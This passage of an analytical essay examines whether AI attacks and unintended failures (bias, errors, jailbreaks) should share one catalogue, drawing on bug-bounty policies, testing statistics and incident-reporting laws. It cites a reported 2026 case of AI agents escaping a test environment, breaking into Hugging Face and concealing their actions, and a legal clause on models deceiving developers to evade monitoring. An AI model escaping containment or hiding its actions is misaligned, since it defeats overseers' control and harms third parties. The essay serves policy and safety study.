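The objection fails for face verification, even under the CVE programme's narrow definition. A system that accepts one impostor in 72 from a particular group gives unauthorised people access, and anyone with a suitable accomplice can exploit that. The weakness is also an injustice, because it leaves the group's own members with poorly protected accounts. NVIDIA's further point, that a defect common to all models needs no identifier, does not apply either, because the demographic differences vary greatly between algorithms and users of a particular version can replace it with a better one.

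The objection is much stronger for the stadium's watchlist and for hiring. Security engineers normally treat the operator as the party to protect, but the operator of a biased system may lose nothing or may even gain, as the police thought they did from the lower threshold. If the operator decides which vulnerabilities are worth fixing, it can easily overlook the interests of the people the system misjudges. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, learned of the police algorithm's bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

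Some systems discriminate exactly as their owners specified. Suppose a landlord orders software that gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, and the software works as ordered. The order creates no security weakness, and under Cattell and colleagues' definition the software has no flaw, because its behaviour is within the stated intent and scope. A tester who reported the problem to the landlord would be told that the software was working as intended. AVID's wider definition doesn't clearly cover this case, because it requires a failure, and someone would first have to specify a standard that the software fails to meet.

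Discrimination law supplies that standard, whether or not the software is defective. A court can find that the landlord treated applicants differently because of their origin and require the landlord to stop. Calling the scoring rule a vulnerability would add little to the case and might suggest that the fault lay in the software rather than in the landlord's order.

Most demographic bias is not specified in this way, and in those cases a technical report can help the people affected. A regulator needs to know each group's false match rate at the threshold in use before it can judge whether a police force has treated people lawfully. The same figures would help a bank decide whether to let customers log in with their faces.

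## Reasons for and against one classification

A face login that accepts too many impostors from one demographic group treats that group unfairly and also lets thieves in. If a catalogue lists the problem only under fairness or only under security, the people responsible for the other may miss it. Cases like this are a reason to put attacks and unintended failures in one catalogue, but they don't show that the two should share a heading, a severity scale or a team.

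### Shared weaknesses and shared harm

One argument for joining the two kinds is that repairing a weakness prevents both the accidents and the attacks it can lead to. A single weakness often does lead to both. An agent that obeys stray remarks in a document will also obey planted ones, and a gap in the training data causes the same errors whether someone left it by accident or on purpose. But a repair may work against only one of them. Adversarial training, for example, has made some image classifiers worse in fog. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case, in which a defence that attackers can bypass still makes a classifier much more reliable on noisy pictures. Similarly, training a language model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm even though jailbreaks get around it. Marking such a weakness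 simply as "fixed" or "not fixed" in a catalogue would therefore be inaccurate.

Another argument for one classification is that a pedestrian's broken leg is just as painful whether the car's detector failed because of an oversight or sabotage. If a catalogue exists to prevent injuries, it seems wrong to leave out an injury because nobody intended it. This is a good reason to grade both kinds of failure by the harm they do.

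However, the injured person's legal claim may depend on whether there was an attacker. Qi and colleagues write that, under US law, a company that had no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model caused. But if the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, and there is no settled standard for reasonable AI security.

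### Unknown intent and a common vocabulary

People who find a failure often can't tell whether anyone intended it. A classifier that misreads snowy signs may have learned from careless annotators or from a saboteur. Even when investigators know who did what, they may disagree about whether it was an attack. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which casual users give a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, citing Tay as an example. A catalogue that required reporters to state intent would force many of them to guess.

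This is a good reason not to sort new reports by intent, but a catalogue can keep the distinction and let people leave the intent blank. The MIT repository does something similar with its "other" category. Besides, a developer deciding what to repair mostly needs to know whether someone could exploit the weakness, not whether someone already has. Testers can investigate this by trying to exploit the weakness themselves.

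Siva Kumar and colleagues listed both kinds together for a more practical reason, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. They discussed an early version of their taxonomy with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. Developers and lawyers often mistook machine-learning failures for conventional software attacks, such as data theft. A lawyer who makes this mistake may look for a break-in when the attacker only sent ordinary queries.

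Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process, which they offer as evidence that the taxonomy was useful. But the guides its staff received were mainly for dealing with attacks, so the change suggests that a list of attacks was useful to Microsoft, but not that it helped to include unintended failures in the same list.

People can also share a vocabulary that distinguishes the two kinds. Qi and colleagues give an example from nuclear diplomacy. Chinese has a single word for both safety and security, *anquan*, and so does Russian, *bezopasnost*. The United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because security information could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore had to specify which of the two they meant.

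### Losses before causes

Engineers can also start with the harm and consider intent later. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an approach that Young and Leveson proposed in 2014, which starts with unacceptable losses and works down to the constraints that would prevent them. For a driverless car, one such loss is hitting a pedestrian. The analyst next asks which actions could lead to it, such as not braking, braking too late or releasing the brakes too soon. The analyst looks for causes only after that, and puts darkness, fog, deleted training pictures and misleading stickers on the same list.

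Designers control their own system but not the people who might attack it. A constraint on the system can also protect against causes that nobody has thought of. For example, Replit's separate development database limits the damage whether an agent is confused or hijacked. *SAFE and Secure* describes a related method that combines a model of the adversary with the usual categories of faults, and lets analysts separate the cause of an error from its immediate effect on a component.

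This approach only postpones the distinction between accidents and attacks, because someone still has to decide how strong each constraint must be. A setting that blocks deletions may stop an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but not an adversary who can change the setting. The approach also requires people to list the unacceptable losses in advance, which is easier for a car than for a language model with thousands of uses.

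### One formula for three error rates

There is also a mathematical argument for treating accidents and attacks as one problem. Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of designing a model for the worst case among several possible distributions of inputs. Let U be a set of such distributions, and let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. The developer looks for the model f that minimises

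max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where E_Q is the average over the distribution Q. Different choices of U produce three of the error rates that testers use:

- If U contains only P, the distribution in ordinary use, the result is average error.
- If U contains one distribution for each group, the result is worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues trained their bird classifier for this case.
- If U contains every distribution that an adversary could produce by changing each input from P by at most ε, without changing the right answer, the result is error under attack.

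In the last case, the worst distribution moves each input to a point where the model fails, if one is within reach, so the average loss equals the error under attack.

Suppose a developer tests a sign classifier on 800 signs by day and 200 at night. It misreads 8 of the daytime signs and 20 of the night-time ones. An adversary with stickers could make it misread 300 of the 1,000 signs, including the 28 it already misreads. Its average error is 2.8%, its worst-group error is 10% and its error under attack is 30%. All three figures come from the same classifier and the same formula, and only U differs.

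The formula also shows that worst-group error doesn't fit the way Qi and colleagues divide the subject. They associate safety with minimising the average loss on a fixed distribution, and security with minimising the worst loss an adversary can cause. Worst-group error is also a worst case, but it doesn't require an adversary, since a classifier can fail simply because it is dark.

However, two problems with the same mathematical form can need different remedies. The developer could reduce the errors at night by adding ordinary night pictures, and could make the classifier resist stickers by training it on daytime pictures of signs with stickers. Each remedy would probably do little for the other problem.

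Combining both problems in one set U can even make matters worse. The largest error would be the 30% under attack, and halving the number of errors at night would not lower it unless the corrected signs also happened to resist stickers. If training aimed only to reduce the largest error, improving accuracy at night would therefore help little or not at all until the error under attack had fallen to about 10%.

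Many failures also fall outside the formula. U describes which inputs the model may receive, and the loss describes what counts as a mistake. When the robot breaks the vase, the fault is in its reward, so changing U will not correct it. An attacker can also copy a model by sending ordinary queries, without causing any wrong answers.

### Adversaries who adapt

Past accidents help engineers predict future ones as long as conditions stay similar. They are much less useful for predicting attacks, because adversaries choose the conditions and respond to defences. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker might trigger a failure every time even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

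Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly approves a refund in one of every million conversations. With five million conversations a year, the shop can expect about five mistakes. But a fraudster who discovers the wording that causes the mistake can use it repeatedly until the shop notices, so the yearly average doesn't indicate how much the fraudster could take.

Accident rates can also become unreliable. Qi and colleagues accept that rare and unexpected accidents still happen, and an agent can change its surroundings so much that earlier tests no longer apply. But improving a car's performance in fog does not make the fog thicker, whereas an attacker may well switch methods after a developer blocks the first one.

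Developers therefore need to estimate separately how often a failure occurs in ordinary use and how much effort an adversary would need to cause it. Both estimates can go in the same catalogue entry.

### Different skills and different stopping points

Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they could do and how. Quality assurance means checking that the system works as it should in the conditions its makers expect.

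Attacks and unintended failures require different skills to address, but the Eticas taxonomy often groups risks that need different methods. Its Bias and Fairness category includes some risks that require statistical analysis, some that require reviewing content with the affected communities, and some that require long-term monitoring. If those risks can share a category, the difference between threat modelling and quality assurance isn't enough to justify separate categories for attacks and unintended failures.

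The company's own privacy example, in which GPT-4 disclosed e-mail addresses more often as adversarial pressure increased, also combines ordinary and adversarial conditions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues rated the severity of the three results 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the highest rating set the overall grade at E, the worst. An average would have hidden that the model disclosed nothing without pressure. The single heading worked because the auditors reported each condition separately.

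Singhal draws a different distinction between safety and security, based on when the work can stop. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so engineers can stop when the remaining risk is low enough for society to tolerate. Singhal argues that security against an adaptive adversary has "no such resting point", only criteria that the system's owner chooses. For instance, a carmaker and its regulator might agree on an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians, but an attacker could make the car unsafe the following week with a new kind of sticker.

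The contrast is less sharp in practice. Singhal accepts that society may change its mind about which risks are tolerable, and presents the distinction as analytical, not as a fixed border between disciplines. Security teams also stop at some point, if only because their budgets are limited.

Singhal's argument is more convincing about who decides which risks are acceptable. AI developers publish "safety frameworks" that set danger thresholds for their own models. Singhal considers these frameworks a form of security, since the developer, not society, makes that judgment. If a catalogue lists a remaining risk as "acceptable", readers need to know who accepted it. This matters for unintended failures too, because a stadium's owner may accept a rate of false alarms that innocent visitors would reject.

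Different stopping points do not require separate engineering processes. Singhal notes that the technical report IEC TR 63069 already gives guidance on applying a functional-safety standard and a security standard together.

### The UK institute's change of remit

Qi and colleagues warn that conflating safety and security can leave one of them "on the back burner". In a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in connection with AI security. This is weak evidence, because a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. Their example of medical devices is stronger evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing their safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress followed with legislation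 in 2022.

A change at the UK's AI Safety Institute also tests the warning. In November 2023, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* defined AI safety as dealing with harms that could be "deliberate or accidental". The institute planned to test models for capabilities that criminals could use, weak safeguards, the risk that people might lose control of the models, and effects on society such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

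On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those who objected.

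It is unclear how much work the institute gave up. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, bias was part of its remit but not a priority.

The government also didn't divide the work between attacks and unintended failures. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". So the institute kept at least one kind of unintended failure in its remit, while Kyle left bias to other programmes in the department.

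The meaning of "security" had also changed. In 2023 the government defined AI security as the protection of AI systems from attackers, but much of the work it announced in 2025 was about protecting the public from people who use AI to commit crimes. A fraudster can use a chatbot to write convincing e-mails without attacking the chatbot. The new remit also gave no priority to any kind of bias, even though bias in a face-recognition login can help an attacker.

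The case therefore only partly supports the warning. Neither the broad definition of safety nor the explicit listing of bias in the 2023 document protected the work on bias. Ministers decided which harms mattered most, and they could have done so under any set of headings.

The broad definition remained in use after the institute changed its name. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, still describes the government's interpretation as covering accidental and deliberate harm, and includes biased training data among the risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe the institute's current remit as that of a security research body. They want it to help build up Britain's AI-testing industry, and say this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. Returning to work on bias would presumably need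 a similar decision.

### Managed together but kept distinct

Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security together while naming each one explicitly. They define safety as preventing a system from harming the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Lin and colleagues similarly recommend addressing both kinds of problem with red-teaming, in which testers search for ways to make a system fail, and with monitoring that can detect both dangerous malfunctions and signs of a break-in.

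Jailbreaks show why it helps to consider both aims. Critics argue that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for making a bomb are too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has still failed, which will matter more as models become more capable. An entry that records both the failed safeguard and the present danger avoids missing the first or exaggerating the second.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security both by what needs protection and by whether there is an adversary, but these tests can conflict. If a chatbot accidentally shows one customer's records to another, it breaches confidentiality, which is a security property, but there is no adversary.

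In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, according to Rough, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Rough lists this among incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The incident was both an unintended failure for OpenAI, whose engineers needed to find out why the agents had escaped, and a break-in at Hugging Face, whose security staff needed to find out how they had got in. A catalogue that made people choose between "accident" and "attack" would record only one of these.

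## How attacks and failures are tested, reported and counted

Someone reporting a jailbreak can attach the prompt that worked, but someone reporting that a hiring model favours men can't prove it with one woman's rejected CV, because a fair model also rejects some women. Many of the companies and databases that might receive such reports are set up for only one of these kinds of report.

### What a report has to prove

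To show that an attack is possible, a tester needs just one input that makes the system fail, provided other people can reproduce the result. The tester also needs a control. If a classifier misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, that is evidence of an attack only if it reads the same sign correctly without them. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should repeat the prompt and report how often the attack worked. A claim that the attack usually works, or that one product resists it better than another, needs a proper sample.

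Claims of bias or unreliability are about rates from the start. Suppose a tester sends a hiring model 100 CVs from women and 100 equally good ones from men, and it invites 30 women and 40 men to interview. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between samples, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two invitation rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of CVs. Here it is 6.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed gap of 10 points, so it runs from −3 to 23 points, and the model may not be biased at all. With 1,000 CVs in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from 6 to 14 points, which is good evidence of bias.

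A tester who compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. If a model treats everyone equally and the tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Testers can legitimately report only their worst results when demonstrating an attack, but doing so is misleading in a report on unintended failures. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts and submits the 50 most harmful answers shows that the model can produce such answers and which prompts an attacker could use, but not how often ordinary users would see them. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias may rest on results selected in this way, and that outsiders may be unable to tell. But a company can also dismiss a valid report by claiming that its system is operating within normal limits, when nobody else has the data to check.

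The proposed remedy is an appeal process. The person reporting a flaw starts it by submitting at least one example, with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The company can reject the report because the examples don't support it, the problem is outside the model's stated scope, the behaviour is consistent with the model's stated intent, or the statistics are inadequate. An independent panel can then ask the company for its own data, including confidential data that the person who made the report never sees. The panel would also have to decide how much imprecision to allow. If a company promises that its model is free of demographic bias and states no margin of error, strictly speaking any gap between groups breaks the promise.

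Attacks and unintended failures also require different evidence that a repair worked. A developer can rerun a reported attack, but even if the original prompt is now blocked, a reworded one may still work. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the submitted examples and testing each new version of the system with them, because a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. For an unintended failure, the developer can test a fresh random sample of requests. If 1,000 random requests produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is a poor guide to how often an adversary would succeed, because an adversary doesn't choose requests at random.

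### Peaks and averages

Testers who have several results need a way to combine them into a severity score. In the privacy example from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, GPT-4 disclosed e-mail addresses from its prompt in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as adversarial pressure rose, and the highest rate determined the score. The mean rate, 45%, would not have reached their top severity level for this kind of leak, which starts at 60%. The model dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how current models behave.

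An average also depends on how many easy tests the auditor includes. Adding seven more tests without pressure, each with a disclosure rate of 0%, would lower the mean to 13.5% and leave the peak at 84%. The peak can only stay the same or rise as the auditor adds harder tests, so a company that tests its model thoroughly may get a worse grade than one that hardly tests. Grades based on peaks are comparable only between models given the same tests.

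Galdon Clavell and colleagues also label how widespread a problem is, and call this one "systemic" because two of the three results reached at least severity 3. They use stricter thresholds when a model reveals personal data memorised in training, and the top severity starts at a leak rate of 30%. They reason that a user who types an address into a prompt has some awareness of the exposure, while a person whose address was in the training data may have none. A leak rate of 40% therefore gets the top severity for memorised data but a lower one for data in the prompt. They describe these thresholds as a first attempt, and say that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate.

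Reporting the highest observed failure rate makes sense for attacks, because an adversary will choose the conditions that work best, but it can exaggerate how often unintended failures occur. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% for each of 20 groups, and a tester checks 50 people from each. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will typically be about 18%. Before reporting this as the worst-group error, the tester should retest that group with new people.

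### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports from outsiders. Some run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and others accept reports without paying. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies.

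The table shows how often those policies explicitly included or excluded some common problems.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. Still, companies don't seem to simply accept reports of attacks and reject reports of accidents, since jailbreaks are attacks and most of the policies that mention them exclude them. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Companies were most willing to accept reports of breaches of a familiar security property, such as one customer reading another's data.

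Eight companies excluded problems without sufficient demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason for exclusion. Seven excluded problems where the model was behaving as expected, and five excluded problems that could not be reproduced reliably. The last reason is particularly likely to exclude reports about rates. A model that wrongly rejects 5% more women than men will not reject the same woman every time if its answers vary, but the gap can still be reproduced across a large sample.

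Companies that exclude AI problems from their reward programs may still accept reports of them. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent people reporting these problems to another channel, such as an online form, where they could not earn a reward. A policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities also doesn't show whether the company fixes them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs on a user's machine.

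Only 33 bug bounties published rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. Piao and colleagues estimate that 5% of all the companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxicity or misinformation. They want companies to track these problems and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that bug bounties should cover them.

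Companies have paid for reports of bias before. In 2021, Twitter ran a public contest to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, ran a controlled comparison rather than collecting examples of bad crops. He altered artificial faces and found that the algorithm favored versions that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Bias bounties have remained uncommon, although by the time of Piao and colleagues' study, the travel company Skyscanner was giving testers a sample query for finding bias.

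### Legal protection for testers in the United States

Researchers who report a problem may also worry about legal action. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Good-faith security research has such an exemption.

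In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the request also covered sharing methods for exposing and correcting bias. The proposal expanded to include broader "trustworthiness" research, such as studies of sexually explicit outputs and outputs that infringe copyright.

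Supporters argued that researchers were avoiding such work because they lacked the protection that security researchers have. The *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) from Joint Academic Researchers and the Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which campaigns for security research, cited an open letter with more than 350 signatories. The signatures show that the worry was widespread, but not how many studies it had prevented. Opponents replied that supporters had not met their burden of proof, including on whether the research would infringe copyright.

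The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against exempting AI researchers from the DMCA's anti-hacking rules in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that the harms described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. An exemption would not, for example, restore a researcher's account that an AI company had closed. Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to protect it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported an exemption.

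The refusal did not make bias testing illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that the Copyright Office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The center supported the exemption, so it had an interest in presenting the result favourably. Still, the clarification helps researchers who only send a chatbot ordinary prompts, though it is less reassuring for those who have to get past an access control.

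The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that exemption looks likely to continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December 2026. Under this procedure, research on bias can't get its own exemption before October 2027.

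Criminal law has a similar gap. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, has tried to extend this kind of protection to people who study unintended AI behaviour. Its framework launched on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies that adopt the framework authorise such testing in advance, but it doesn't bind other companies.

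### Which failures must be reported

The main AI laws on incident reporting select failures largely by the harm they cause, so a developer may have to report one even if nobody attacked the system. California's SB 53, which covers the developers of the largest models, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
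- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

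Only the entry on parameters requires an unauthorised act by someone outside the developer's control. Most unintended failures still don't qualify under the other entries. If a chatbot gives one patient fatal medical advice, its developer has not obviously lost control of it. Demographic bias and the deletion of Lemkin's database don't qualify either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a harder case because they tried to conceal what they had done. Whether the incident qualifies under the entry on deception depends on whom they deceived and how much it reveals about catastrophic risk.

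New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it leaves out much the same unintended failures. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act covers more everyday failures. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring model that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident without physically harming anyone. However, an amendment has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software,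 until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in a digital product when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If the vulnerability has only caused accidents, this duty does not apply, although a separate one for severe security incidents might. *Policy Pulse* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the start of the Act's reporting duties, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days.

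### What the counts measure

The available counts reflect these rules about what people can report. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and classified roughly 1.57%, or about 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of all entries) were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in the software that runs models. The other third, about 670 entries (0.52%), concerned adversarial threats to AI itself.

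A CVE requires a security impact, so this small share doesn't measure how often models fail without an attacker. It is also an uncertain measure of attacks. Maugeri used AI agents to sort the entries, with one agent checking another's work. When nearly all entries belong to one class, even a good classifier can distort the count of the others. If it wrongly assigned just 0.5% of the ordinary entries to AI, it would add about 630 false cases, almost as many as the whole adversarial group. It could also miss real cases, especially where an entry describes the problem briefly. Maugeri therefore wants more detailed entries, and notes that several classes of attack in the US standards institute's catalogue rarely appear among the entries.

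A CVE entry records a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. In 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases for cases where someone had exploited an AI component to do harm. They found six clear cases, 27 partial ones, and another eight that might have qualified but lacked detail.

Even the six are debatable. In one, attackers substituted a malicious file for a component that PyTorch, a machine learning software library, depended on. The victims were using AI software, but the weakness lay in how the software was distributed, so the case seems to fail the criterion about AI components. In another, people slightly altered posts containing COVID-19 disinformation so that Facebook's filters would not recognise it.

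Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that the total may be low because such attacks were rare, because victims kept quiet to protect their reputations, or because reports went to private databases or used words that the search missed. The two general cybersecurity databases produced no cases, possibly because their editors didn't recognise AI weaknesses as vulnerabilities. The total is therefore better read as the number of attacks the search could find than as an estimate of how many happened.

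Databases of AI incidents include failures without an attacker, so they give a very different picture. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, that involved companies in their study. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26%, safety failures and limitations for 25%, misinformation for 15% and breaches of privacy for 11%. The database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. Journalists can easily report a chatbot's offensive answer, but a company may deal with a stolen login without disclosing it, or never notice the theft.

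These shares describe the type of harm, not the intent behind it. A toxic answer may follow a jailbreak or an innocent question, and a privacy breach may be an attack or a mistake. Piao and colleagues also report a combined 29% share for attacks on AI systems and models that lack capability or robustness, so that figure doesn't separate attacks from ordinary errors. Dividing the incidents by intent would require finding out how each one began, and a news report about a harmful answer may not include what the user typed.

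Incident counts are also a poor guide to how many people are affected. If a fraudster fools a bank's face login ten times, a database might list ten attacks. If a biased hiring model wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants over two years, the database might list one unintended failure, and only if someone compares enough applications to notice the bias.
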